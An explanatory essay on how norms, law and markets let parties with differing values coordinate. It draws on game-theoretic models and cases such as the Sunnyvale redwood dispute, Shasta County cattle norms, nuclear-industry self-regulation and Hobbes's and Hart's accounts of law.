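# Norms, law and markets as ways to coordinate parties with divergent values

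## What it means to coordinate parties whose values differ

In social theory, parties such as neighbours, firms or states coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another so that each does better than if all had acted separately. The parties often want different things, and social theorists have long asked how they can act together without first persuading one another to share the same values. Theorists have concentrated on three means: norms, which a group upholds by approval and disapproval; laws, which officials apply and enforce; and markets, in which parties trade at prices they agree on. Economists, lawyers, sociologists and philosophers still argue about which works best and when, now including for the companies and governments that compete to develop AI.

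### A dispute over a back fence

Two neighboring households in California could have used norms, law or a market to settle a dispute over trees. In July 2001 Mark Vargas told the couple behind him, Carolynn Bissett and Richard Treanor, that he planned to install solar panels and needed their row of eight redwoods removed, shortened or replaced with smaller trees. The Christian Science Monitor's *Solar energy trumps shade in California prosecution of tree owner* covers the dispute over the next seven years. The neighbors stopped speaking after that one conversation in 2001, and they disagree about whether Vargas offered to pay for the removal and who first threatened legal action.

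A shared custom about sunlight might have been enough to settle the dispute, with embarrassment and gossip to enforce it. The custom could have been that whoever was there first keeps what they have, or that a good neighbour trims when asked. But there is no sign that people in that suburb had one, and the households were hardly part of the same community. Their gardens touched, but their front doors were nearly a mile apart by road, in different cities.

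Payment was also possible. California law recognises a "solar easement", a right to receive sunlight across someone else's land, which Solar Roadmap's *Summary of California Solar Access Laws* describes a homeowner negotiating with the neighbours.

Instead, the couple were prosecuted under the Solar Shade Control Act, a little-known state law of 1978 that made it a crime to let trees shade a neighbour's panels. They had planted their redwoods between 1997 and 1999, before the panels went up, but the Act did not exempt trees for having been planted first, and two of the redwoods had since grown to shade more than a tenth of the panels around midday. In December 2007 a judge convicted the couple and ordered two of the eight trees cut down.

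### Norm, law and market

A norm is a rule of conduct that people in a group expect one another to follow and enforce through approval, disapproval or exclusion, not state force. It changes behaviour through these expectations and through how people feel when they fall short. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey of the legal and economic research, use the word only for regular behaviour that people support at least partly because they think it right. They call regular behaviour without any such attitude a convention. A convention can become a norm. Drivers may start keeping to the right only to avoid collisions, but once everyone expects it, people come to see driving on the left as immoral as well as foolish.

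In *Social Norms, the Invisible Hand, and the Law*, Anomaly and Brennan also distinguish between the feelings that lead people to follow norms. A person feels guilt for breaking a rule he accepts, even if no one else knows. Other people's disapproval stings only if he believes they have noticed, so he can escape it by misbehaving in secret. A norm can also exist without most people living up to it. Anomaly and Brennan give the example of heroism among soldiers, which few achieve but nearly all use to judge one another.

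Law consists of publicly stated rules with an authoritative procedure for interpreting and changing them, usually backed by organised coercion. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1947) distinguished law from what he called convention (close to a norm in the sense used here) by who punishes violations. A rule is law if a specially empowered staff punishes violations, and convention if ordinary members of the group do so on their own authority. The distinction doesn't depend on severity, since Weber observed that an informal boycott can hurt more than any legal penalty. He accepted that, by this test, rules between states would not count as law, because they rest on disapproval and on reprisals by the injured party. The word "usually" in the definition above allows treaties to count as law, without settling how well they work.

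A market is the voluntary exchange of rights at agreed prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) describes markets as institutions where individuals or groups exchange goods and services, usually for money. "Rights" is more useful here because it covers cases where no object changes hands. If Vargas had bought an easement, for example, his neighbours would have had a duty to leave the light alone. Prices influence behaviour by making some actions more expensive or more rewarding than others, and the buyer need not approve of the seller. Weber thought that dealers who each follow their own interest react alike to the same situation, and that the resulting regularities are often far more stable than conduct based on a sense of duty.

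In practice, norms, law and markets overlap. The easement itself was created under the California Civil Code. Anomaly and Brennan point out that legislators and voters follow norms of their own when they make law. Weber remarked that people who obey a rule very often don't know whether it is custom, convention or law.

### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to describe the kind of problem two parties face. Each number below (a "payoff") measures how good an outcome is for a party, judged by everything that party cares about. This can include other people's welfare, so the reasoning does not assume selfishness, and two charities with different causes can face the same problem as two rival firms. Payoffs show how much better or worse one outcome is than another for a single party, but a 3 for A need not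 represent the same amount of value as a 3 for B.

In the restraint game, each party either holds back or pushes ahead. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A pushes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by pushing ahead. If B pushes ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pushing ahead. A therefore gains 1 by pushing ahead whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both push ahead and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promising beforehand to hold back does not help if they meet only once and nothing else changes, because each still gains by breaking the promise.

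Anomaly and Brennan describe a many-player prisoner's dilemma in an imagined tribe whose members leave animal carcasses lying about. The carcasses stink, draw predators and spread disease, but each person who leaves one avoids all the work of clearing it up and suffers only a fraction of the harm it causes. A norm, a law or a market can help only by changing what each person gains or loses from leaving a carcass, whether through disapproval, a penalty or a payment for restraint.

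The common-rule game poses a different difficulty. Both parties want to follow the same rule, and each has a favourite.

| | B follows rule X | B follows rule Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows rule X** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A follows rule Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Once both parties follow X, neither wants to abandon it alone, since doing so would reduce its payoff to 0. The same holds for Y. Either rule therefore needs no outside enforcement once both follow it, and the difficulty lies in settling on one. Suppose the parties cannot talk and each chooses at random, favouring the rule it prefers. The only odds that neither has reason to change are those where each picks its preferred rule three times in four. They then choose different rules five times in eight and average 0.75 each, which is less than the 1 that either would get by accepting the other's preferred rule. If they instead tossed a coin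 that both could see and followed the result, each would average 2.

Anomaly and Brennan give a larger example, in which two tribesmen, Odin and Thor, must settle on carrying carcasses away, burying them or burning them. If both carry, Odin gets 25 and Thor gets 30; if both bury, they get 35 and 30; if both burn, they get 20 and 25. Once any of the three practices is established, it holds, because each man loses by departing from it alone. Yet both men do worse by burning than by either alternative. The two disagree little, since burying is best for Odin and no option is better for Thor. The example therefore illustrates a separate danger, that a group can settle firmly on a rule that every member likes less than another available rule.

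The remaining case is pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's equal loss. If A gets 1, B gets −1, and vice versa. The two parties never both prefer one outcome to another, so a norm, statute or price can decide who wins but cannot produce mutual gain.

Few real disputes are pure conflict, since fighting usually uses up resources. If two parties with even chances contest a plot worth $10,000 to either of them, and each spends $3,000 on lawyers, each can expect to gain $2,000 on average. A coin toss without lawyers would give each an average of $5,000. Their interests are still opposed over who gets the plot, but both gain from a less expensive way of deciding. Even armies have found a shared interest in how they settle a conflict. Weber mentions the battle of Fontenoy, where a herald invited the English to fire first.

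### Values, interests and beliefs

Parties can be at odds for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. They differ in values when they ultimately want different things or think different things right. They differ in interest when each wants more of something scarce. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, a paper in the sociology of conflict, similarly defines a conflict of interest as a clash of preferences over how to distribute a scarce resource. Parties differ in belief when they disagree about what is true.

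The Sunnyvale dispute involved both scarcity and a difference in values. The trees and the solar panels could not both have the sunlight over the fence, and this would have been true even if the two households had shared every taste. But the households also valued different things. Bissett had planted the redwoods to grow old with, in the house where she grew up, while Vargas was delighted to make his own electricity. Photographs and a tape measure can settle a difference of belief, such as how much shade the trees cast, but not whether a redwood matters more than a solar panel.

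People can overestimate how much differing values contribute to a dispute. The press treated the case as a clash of values, trees against solar power, but the tree owners drove a hybrid and Vargas drove an electric car, as well as two SUVs and a diesel pickup. Their broadly shared concern for the environment did not settle who should get the light.

Still, conflicts of interest and conflicts of value intensify each other. Sociologists have long distinguished the two; Aubert (1963), in *Competition and dissensus*, treated them as separate types of conflict with their own types of resolution. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* proposes that a conflict over a scarce resource grows more intense when the parties derive their positions from opposed values, and Druckman, introducing later work on interests and values, reports that experiments support the idea. A party that sees its share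 as a matter of principle finds it harder to compromise.

Shared values would help the parties in both games, but would fully solve only the restraint game. Suppose the payoffs are comparable and each party cares about the other's payoff as much as its own. In the restraint game, mutual restraint is then worth 6 to each party, one-sided pushing 4 and mutual pushing 2, so each holds back whatever the other does, and neither is tempted to exploit the other. In the common-rule game, each party now values agreement on X or Y equally, at 4, and a mismatch at 0. They no longer disagree about which rule is better, but they could still choose different ones, so they need some way to pick, just as two well-meaning drivers need to know which side of the road to use.

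### What "best" could mean

Anomaly and Brennan conclude that whether norms or laws should prevail depends on the political institutions and on the case. That seems right, and it makes the standards of comparison matter more. This report relies mainly on five.

The first consideration is compliance, which means that the parties do what the rule requires, including when nobody is looking. A rule cannot guide people who have never heard of it, however heavy the penalty. The Solar Shade Control Act had gone almost unnoticed for three decades, and Treanor said that he and his wife woke up one morning in violation of criminal law.

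Another consideration is the money and effort spent on bargaining, monitoring and punishment, along with the harm done by mistakes. State Senator Joe Simitian (2008) says in *"Trees vs. Solar" Issue Put to Rest in the Capitol* that the couple paid more than $35,000 in legal fees. The public paid for the prosecutor. The conviction did not end the dispute. By July 2008, the news site Grist reported, Vargas had sued again, this time also over tree roots in a storm drain and an alleged "spite fence".

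A rule must also be able to change when circumstances do, and law has an advantage here that the philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous in 1961. He imagined a society with only customary rules and argued that as it grew, people would be uncertain what the rules were, have no way to update them, and waste effort fighting over who had broken them. Law addresses these defects with rules for recognising, changing and adjudicating other rules. Gardner (2013), in *Why Law Might Emerge*, stresses that this is a fable, not a history of any actual society, and reviews the complaint that it covertly praises law. Hart's three defects are best treated as questions to ask about any mechanism. The California case supports him, at least on change. Within eight months of the conviction, the state had a new statute, which Simitian wrote, exempting trees planted before the panels and ending criminal prosecution.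 Norms have no such procedure for change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many persist though they are inefficient and even widely disliked.

The fourth standard is who is left out. A norm may serve the group and ignore outsiders, a market serves those who can pay, and a law can override the interests of whoever lost the vote. Weber wrote that when agreement is not unanimous, the majority in effect imposes the order on the minority. The new California statute passed both chambers unanimously, but it still shifted a burden from people with old trees to people who want solar panels near those trees.

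Finally, a rule should survive a shift in power, because parties who are equals when they agree may not stay equals. Weber held that orders people follow merely from expediency are the least stable, habitual ones last longer, and those people regard as binding last longest. This is consistent with his praise for the stability of markets, which run on self-interest. A trader keeps trading as long as it is profitable, while someone who obeys an order from expediency does so because disobedience would leave him worse off. A party that has grown much stronger than its neighbours may be able to disobey without ending up worse off.

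## The case for shared norms

People can keep a norm without a court, a police force or a written contract, which is the main advantage of norms over law and markets. Some scholars hold that people keep norms because they share values. Others hold that they do so because neighbours or trading partners can punish rule-breakers, which doesn't require shared values. The second mechanism is more promising for parties whose values diverge.

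### Order from common values

Weber thought that rules last longest when people regard them as binding. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had already gone further in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), arguing that even markets depend on such rules. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer expected private contracts to hold modern societies together. Durkheim replied that self-interest can unite two people today and set them against each other tomorrow. He also pointed out that a contract is binding because of rules the parties never negotiated. A builder and a client can agree on a price and a date, but they cannot create by contract the rule that contracts must be kept. They also will not foresee every question that might arise, such as what counts as fraud or what one owes the other after a flood. The rules they rely on come partly from law and partly from the moral customs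 of the trade.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons gave the argument its best-known form in *The Structure of Social Action* (1937). He argued that if people pursue their goals rationally, and one person's goals bear no relation to another's, force and fraud will often be the most efficient means. Life should then turn into the war of all against all that Thomas Hobbes described in the seventeenth century. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign whom everyone fears. Parsons thought fear of a sovereign could not explain the order we see, and he concluded that members of a stable society share ultimate values, which they learn early and come to want to follow.

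In the restraint game, such values would change the payoffs. If the guilt a party feels about pushing ahead outweighs the 1 it gains by doing so, holding back becomes its better choice even when nobody is watching, which no system of punishment can achieve.

In *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology*, Dennis Wrong (1961) objected that Parsons and his followers portrayed people as too obedient. They borrowed Freud's idea that people internalise norms, but assumed that people therefore follow them. Freud's patients had internalised norms and broke them anyway, or wanted to, and suffered for it. Wrong also doubted that people want approval above all else, since they also want money, power and sex. A theory in which everyone has absorbed the rules cannot explain why there is so much conflict over them.

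Parsons's remedy poses a more practical difficulty for parties with divergent values, because it consists of the shared values they lack. They might still share a few, such as a respect for promises, while disagreeing about nearly everything else. But Parsons gives them little idea of what to do if they share none.

### Restraint among parties who meet again

The prospects improve if the parties play the restraint game repeatedly. Suppose that neither knows which round will be the last, and that each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, where *d* reflects both the party's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose also that each party holds back until the other pushes ahead, and then pushes ahead in every later round.

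A party that breaks the pattern gains 1 at once, because it gets 4 instead of the 3 that mutual restraint pays. In every later round both push ahead, so it gets 1 instead of 3 and loses 2. Weighted by *d*, the later losses add up to

2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d* / (1 − *d*).

Restraint is worthwhile if this is at least 1, which is true when *d* is at least 1/3. The threat is believable, because pushing ahead is the best reply to someone who is pushing ahead. The calculation requires no guilt or common values, and it applies to neighbours, firms and states.

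Retaliation need not last forever. If the parties return to restraint after two rounds of pushing ahead, a party that breaches loses 2*d* + 2*d*², and restraint is the better choice once *d* reaches about 0.37. With a single round of retaliation, the threshold is 1/2. Forgiveness therefore raises the required *d* only moderately, and it prevents one false suspicion from ending cooperation for good when parties make mistakes.

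Secrecy does more damage. If a breach goes unnoticed for four rounds, the rule-breaker gains 1 in each of them before its losses begin. Restraint then requires *d*⁴ to be at least 1/3, so *d* must be at least about 0.76.

These thresholds are harder to meet for rivals who expect the contest to end soon. Suppose each round lasts a year and each rival values next year's payoff at nine tenths of this year's, provided the contest is still going on. If each notices a breach at once, restraint can survive even when they think the contest has only a 37 percent chance each year of lasting another year. If a breach stays hidden for four years, they must think that chance is at least 84 percent. If both know which round is the last, restraint should unravel completely. Neither can be punished for a breach in the last round, so both push ahead in it. That leaves no reason to hold back in the round before,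 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A contest that ends with a winner may also raise the reward for moving first. If pushing ahead alone were worth 5 instead of 4, *d* would have to be at least 1/2 with prompt detection, and about 0.84 with a four-round delay.

This proves only that restraint is possible. If both parties always push ahead, neither can do better by holding back alone, however much they care about the future. To reach the better outcome, each must expect restraint from the other, and they must agree on what counts as a breach.

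### Cattle and whales

Robert Ellickson, an American law professor, found people who had reached that better outcome with hardly any help from the law. For *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), he interviewed landowners in rural Shasta County, California, to test the economist Ronald Coase's parable about a rancher and a farmer. Coase had argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would use their land in the same way whichever of them the law favoured, because they could trade their legal rights. Shasta County suited the test because its elected supervisors could "close the range" in an area, which made cattle owners liable for any damage their strays did there. In open range, owners were generally not liable for accidental trespass on unfenced land.

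Closing the range had no effect on how residents settled trespass disputes, because they ignored the change rather than bargaining around it. On open and closed range alike, nearly everyone accepted that an owner was responsible for his animals. A good neighbour who found a stray steer phoned its owner, who fetched it promptly and apologised, and nobody asked for money over a little lost grass. Neighbours also dealt with one another over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and they kept a rough mental account of who owed whom across all these dealings. Larry Brennan lost hay worth $300 to $500 to the cattle of a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. When Ellis offered to replace it, Brennan declined, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

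Residents first used gossip against owners who did not control their cattle. If that failed, they might drive the animals somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned the identity of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. In most years nobody sued for damages. One insurance adjuster could not recall any rancher's claim for trespass damage in twenty years.

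Shasta County comes close to the conditions of the repeated game. Most residents expect to deal with one another far into the future, and they soon find out when a steer gets into someone's alfalfa. Retaliation is usually limited to what it takes to get even. But fear of violence also helps keep order there, and no judge checks whether the victim of a reprisal deserved it. Experimenters have found that people in some societies punish the generous as well as the selfish.

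Ellickson generalised from such cases in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989). He proposed that members of a close-knit group tend to develop norms that maximise their joint wealth when dealing with ordinary problems. He called a group close-knit if its members' continuing relationships give each of them enough power and information to control the others informally. A norm maximises wealth if it minimises the sum of transaction costs and uncaptured gains from trade.

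Ellickson tested this on whalers, who often disputed the ownership of a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had killed. In the middle of the nineteenth century a single whale could be worth more than $2,000, at least twice what an average American family earned in a year. Off Greenland, British crews hunted the slow and docile right whale, and a whale belonged to whoever had it on a line. Sperm whales fought harder, and crews who hunted them tended towards a different rule, under which the first ship to harpoon the whale owned it for as long as the ship stayed in fresh pursuit. Both rules rewarded the crew that did the hardest part of the work, and both were clear enough to settle disputes quickly. As far as he could tell, no government or trade association had imposed them, and in about a dozen reported cases British and American judges deferred to whatever custom the whalers could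 prove. He admits that the evidence on the details is fragmentary.

Whalers from several countries could be close-knit because they met at sea, used the same few ports and in many cases came from the same families. Nantucket alone had supplied 149 captains to British ships by 1812. Where such ties are weak, the norms are weak too. Frank Ellis did not care what his neighbours thought of him, and when they complained to the county cattlemen's association, he did not care what other ranchers thought either. Ellickson found only two trespass disputes in which the victim had turned to a lawyer, and all four people involved were poorly integrated into local society. How long people expect to deal with each other also matters. American whalers went to court more often once their industry began to decline, which Ellickson attributes to their seeing their relationships as less enduring. He calls this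 a "scrap of evidence", but it is what one would expect in a repeated game.

The hypothesis concerns only the wealth of the group's members. A rule about who owns a harpooned whale does nothing for people outside the industry, and Ellickson's basic calculation leaves out the danger of killing too many whales.

Writers disagree about how much the cattlemen's norms depended on law. The economist Bryan Caplan (1992) seems to go too far in taking the lesson of Ellickson's 1991 book on Shasta County to be that law is unnecessary for order. County supervisors threatened to close the range unless ranchers restrained an offender, and ranchers took the threat seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* adds that after a closure, cattlemen who could not afford fences gave up their grazing leases in the area. Even *Beastly Neighbors*, a law-journal review of the book, notes places where Ellickson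 himself allows that law influences informal order.

The Shasta evidence also cannot fully separate the effect of sanctions from that of values. Cattlemen defended their norm in moral terms; one said it "isn't right" to feed cattle at a neighbour's expense. The historian Peter Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, objects that Coase and Ellickson both wrongly treat people as rational calculators. The case does show, more narrowly, that residents who fought bitterly over whether to close the range kept to the same rule about stray cattle, so they could share a rule of conduct without agreeing on what the land was for.

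### Pastures, diamonds and a medieval trading network

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had managed a shared pasture, fishery or irrigation system for generations with others that had failed, to find what the successful ones had in common. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a 1517 rule forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who fined violators kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to count the cows carefully.

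Ostrom drew eight design principles from the cases that had lasted:

- Clear boundaries establish who may use the resource and where it ends.
- Rules on use fit local conditions and match what each user contributes to upkeep.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors watch the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
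- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches.
- Users have a cheap and local way to settle disputes.
- The government does not challenge the users' right to organise.
- In larger systems, small groups sit within bigger ones.

Several of these principles correspond to terms in the repeated game. Monitors shorten the time a breach stays hidden, and mild first penalties keep a mistake from destroying cooperation. Boundaries let users know whose restraint they are relying on. None of the principles requires users to share a religion or an idea of the good life. But the list includes the government's tolerance, so Ostrom's communities did not rely entirely on norms.

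Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to Elinor Ostrom's design principles and found the principles well supported. They recommended splitting three of them, for example by separating the monitoring of users from the monitoring of the resource. Their review is good evidence that the principles and success are correlated, but weaker evidence that the principles cause success, since a community that already gets on well may find it easier to set up monitors and hold meetings.

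Merchants face a different problem, because their goods and partners move. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the classic study, describes how diamond dealers in New York passed very valuable stones to one another on credit, often on a spoken agreement alone. Members of their club promised to take disputes to its own arbitrators instead of to court. If a dealer failed to pay what the arbitrators awarded, the club posted his picture with a notice of the debt and word reached diamond exchanges abroad. A dealer with that reputation could hardly go on trading. Many dealers also belonged to the same close Jewish communities, so a bad reputation in the trade would be known at home too. Kostritsky (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Norms*, presents the industry as a complete private system that shuns outside enforcement, but a New York court could enforce the arbitrators'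 award if the loser still refused to pay.

Shared news of this kind has a large effect in the repeated game. Suppose a trader deals with four partners in turn, meeting each every fourth round. If only the partner he cheats will punish him, he has reason to be honest only if *d* is at least 0.76, the same threshold as if his breach had stayed hidden for four rounds. If all four punish him, the threshold drops back to 1/3.

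The economic historian Avner Greif argued in papers of 1989 and 1993 that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, used shared norms to deter their agents from cheating. Many of the traders' letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could easily lie about the price they had fetched. In Greif's account, the Maghribis hired one another as agents, passed on news of cheating, and all refused to employ a known cheat. An agent who stole from one merchant therefore risked losing his income from the whole group.

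Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) challenged this in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argued that the letters do not support the idea of a closed coalition that punished cheats collectively, and that the Maghribis used courts and did business with outsiders. Greif replied the same year that they had treated lawsuits over other matters as evidence about agents, and he counted documents to argue that merchants seldom took agents to court.

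The letters may not show whether agents stayed honest for fear of the courts or of a boycott, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out and so leaves few traces. The Maghribis are therefore weaker evidence than the diamond dealers for order without law, though the mechanism Greif describes is sound.

### Norms among rival firms

Competing firms seem less likely than neighbours to restrain one another. But they may share a reputation, and a scandal at one can lead to regulation of them all. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three dangers of industry self-regulation: bad performers may join to hide among the good ones, members may promise more than they do, and firms may benefit from the better reputation without contributing to it.

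American chemical companies ran into the first two. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Firms had to work on reducing waste, for instance, but not by any particular amount. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

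Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace.

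The evidence that the programme did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They also say that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, which Lenox later attributed to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry had replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

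In the repeated game, a breach that nobody sees or punishes has no later consequences for the player who commits it, so restraint cannot last, however patient the players are. Embarrassment in front of other executives was supposed to serve as the penalty, but each firm assessed its own compliance, so the others had little evidence of a breach. King and Lenox add that the chemical companies were protecting their reputation rather than a physical resource such as a pasture or fishery. They could protect it by changing public opinion as well as by polluting less. The association also had limited freedom to punish, since antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

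Nuclear power companies did better after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Each inspection takes five to six weeks, two of them on site, according to a federal commission's account in NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), an industry blog. INPO grades the plants and tells a gathering of the companies' chief executives who did well and who did badly. Executives from other companies question those who lag, as one nuclear manager explained in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* is the main study of INPO, judged this self-regulation a surprising success. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, also credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk.

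Federal regulation and the need for insurance reinforced the peer pressure. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They borrow Rees's description of the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet". Under federal law, the operators have to share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, and the commentator Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

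Sanctions may not explain the whole difference between the two programmes, because the industries differed in other ways. There were far fewer nuclear operators than chemical firms. In slides for a talk, James Ellis, who headed INPO, listed several more advantages: the utilities served separate regions and competed little, their technology was essentially identical, and they had no trade secrets to protect from one another. Chemical makers often have such secrets, as do the AI developers who have pledged restraint. King and Lenox therefore suggest only as a hypothesis that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can see what firms do and have no stake in excusing it.

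The regulator was not always vigilant, either. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a senior official at the regulator who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. By then INPO had been inspecting plants for more than twenty years, and the regulator had just placed Davis-Besse in its best category.

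## The case for law

A Shasta County rancher who thought a neighbour had wronged him decided for himself what the neighbour deserved, whereas under law someone else decides. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century that people most need an outside judge when they disagree about right and wrong, so law ought to suit parties with divergent values better than norms do. But the parties then have to agree on who makes the law, and they need some protection against whoever enforces it.

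### A common judge

Thomas Hobbes argued for law in *Leviathan* (1651), published as the English Civil War was ending. He thought that people call what they want good and what they dislike evil, and that no common standard exists in nature for settling their disagreements. Each side in a dispute appeals to "right reason", by which it means its own. Unless the parties agree to accept the verdict of an arbitrator or judge, they will come to blows or leave the dispute undecided.

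A judge can help the parties without being wiser than they are. Even a poor verdict can leave both sides better off than a fight if both follow it, as a coin toss would have done for the two claimants to the $10,000 plot. Diverging values therefore strengthen Hobbes's argument and weaken Parsons's, which relies on shared values.

Hobbes also thought that a judge with no force behind him would be useless, so he gave a single sovereign the power to make rules, judge disputes and punish offenders. This concentrates a great deal of power, and later writers have asked how far the three jobs can be separated.

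H.L.A. Hart denied that law is just a sovereign's orders backed by threats. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, summarises his objections. A robber who demands your wallet also gives an order backed by a threat, yet nobody calls it law. Laws bind the people who make them and stay in force when the ruler changes. Many grant powers instead of imposing duties, such as the law of wills, which lets you leave your house to a nephew.

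The whalers' customs show what Hart's rules for recognising, changing and applying other rules would each add. A captain new to the sperm-whale grounds had to learn the custom from other captains. With a rule of recognition, he would have known which text or official to consult. If whales became scarce, a rule of change would have let a legislature impose a quota from a fixed date. And when two captains disagreed about whether a pursuit was still "fresh", they would have known whose decision counted under a rule of adjudication. The captains would not have had to approve of the result. A person can accept that a statute is valid while thinking it foolish, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people can even agree on a ruling for incompatible reasons.

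Custom and deliberate design also tend to produce different rules, as Zdybel argues in *Customary rules versus designed rules*. People learn a custom by trial and error, seeing what others punish and what they tolerate. Each further distinction takes more trials to learn, so simple customs spread more easily. A legislature can announce a complicated rule all at once. It can also adopt a change that helps many people a lot and hurts a few a little. Custom seldom produces such changes because those few will not accept them.

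### How large a penalty must be

Law can solve the restraint game by making a party lose more than the 1 it gains by pushing ahead. Suppose that an authority catches a party that pushes ahead with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty of size *s*. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment times its size, or *ps*. A's payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 | 0 |
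| **A pushes ahead** | 4 − *ps* | 1 − *ps* |

If *ps* is greater than 1, each party does better by holding back, whatever the other does. With a one-in-four chance of a penalty of 5, for example, the expected penalty is 1.25. Pushing ahead then yields 2.75 instead of 4 if the other party holds back, and −0.25 instead of 1 if it does not.

This result is stronger than the repeated game's because it holds even if the parties meet only once, know they are in the last round, or expect the worst of each other. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) describes such penalties as the standard economic account of what law is for, which he finds compelling but incomplete. If the penalty works, nobody pays it, and the main expense is the inspectors and courts. Moving from mutual pushing to mutual restraint is worth 2 to each party, so enforcement is worthwhile if it costs each of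 them less than 2.

A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection, but only to a point, because no court can collect more than a company owns. If the authority catches one breach in four, the penalty must be more than 4, and if it catches one in fifty, more than 50. If a court can collect at most 10, the authority must catch more than one breach in ten, whether the statute concerns pollution or AI.

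Punishing innocent parties by mistake weakens the deterrent too. If a court does this with probability *q*, the difference in expected penalty between pushing ahead and holding back shrinks to (*p* − *q*)*s*. Suppose the court punishes a quarter of those who push ahead and a tenth of those who hold back. The penalty must then exceed about 6.7 instead of 4, and a party that holds back still loses about 0.7 on average.

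### Punishment without police

Hobbes left punishment to the sovereign, but Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, built a model in which ordinary people do all the punishing. In each period two buyers pay a seller in advance, and sometimes the seller can save money by doing a worse job. The buyers deal with him separately, and neither cares what happens to the other. They have no police to call, so they can punish him only by refusing to buy for a while.

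Suppose the price is 10, an honest delivery costs the seller 5, and he values next period's profit at nine tenths of this period's. If he serves both buyers honestly for two periods, he earns 19. If he cheats one of them and only the victim boycotts him in the next period, he earns 19.5, so cheating pays. If both boycott him, he earns only 15. The buyers can therefore deter him only by boycotting together.

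The two buyers may disagree, however, about what counts as cheating. One might keep no spare stock, so a delivery two days late would stop her factory, while the other would hardly notice. Hadfield and Weingast assume that each buyer judges the seller by a private standard that outsiders cannot work out. If the buyers acted on those standards, neither could tell when the other had been wronged, and the seller could not predict a boycott in time to avoid it. All three therefore need one public classification of conduct as wrongful or not. It might come from a merchants' guild, village elders or a court, and whoever supplies it does not need the power to punish anyone.

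The buyers must also be willing to give up trade to punish a wrong done to someone else. Suppose each buyer values a proper delivery at 20, and an undeterred seller would cheat her, by her own standard, one time in five. Buying from him still gains her 6 a period on average, which she gives up when she boycotts. If joint boycotts stopped all the cheating, she would gain 4 in every later period, worth 36 today at the same discount factor of nine tenths. She should therefore join if the public classification covers more than a sixth of the conduct she considers wrongful. If she thinks the other buyer has only an even chance of joining, it must cover more than a third.

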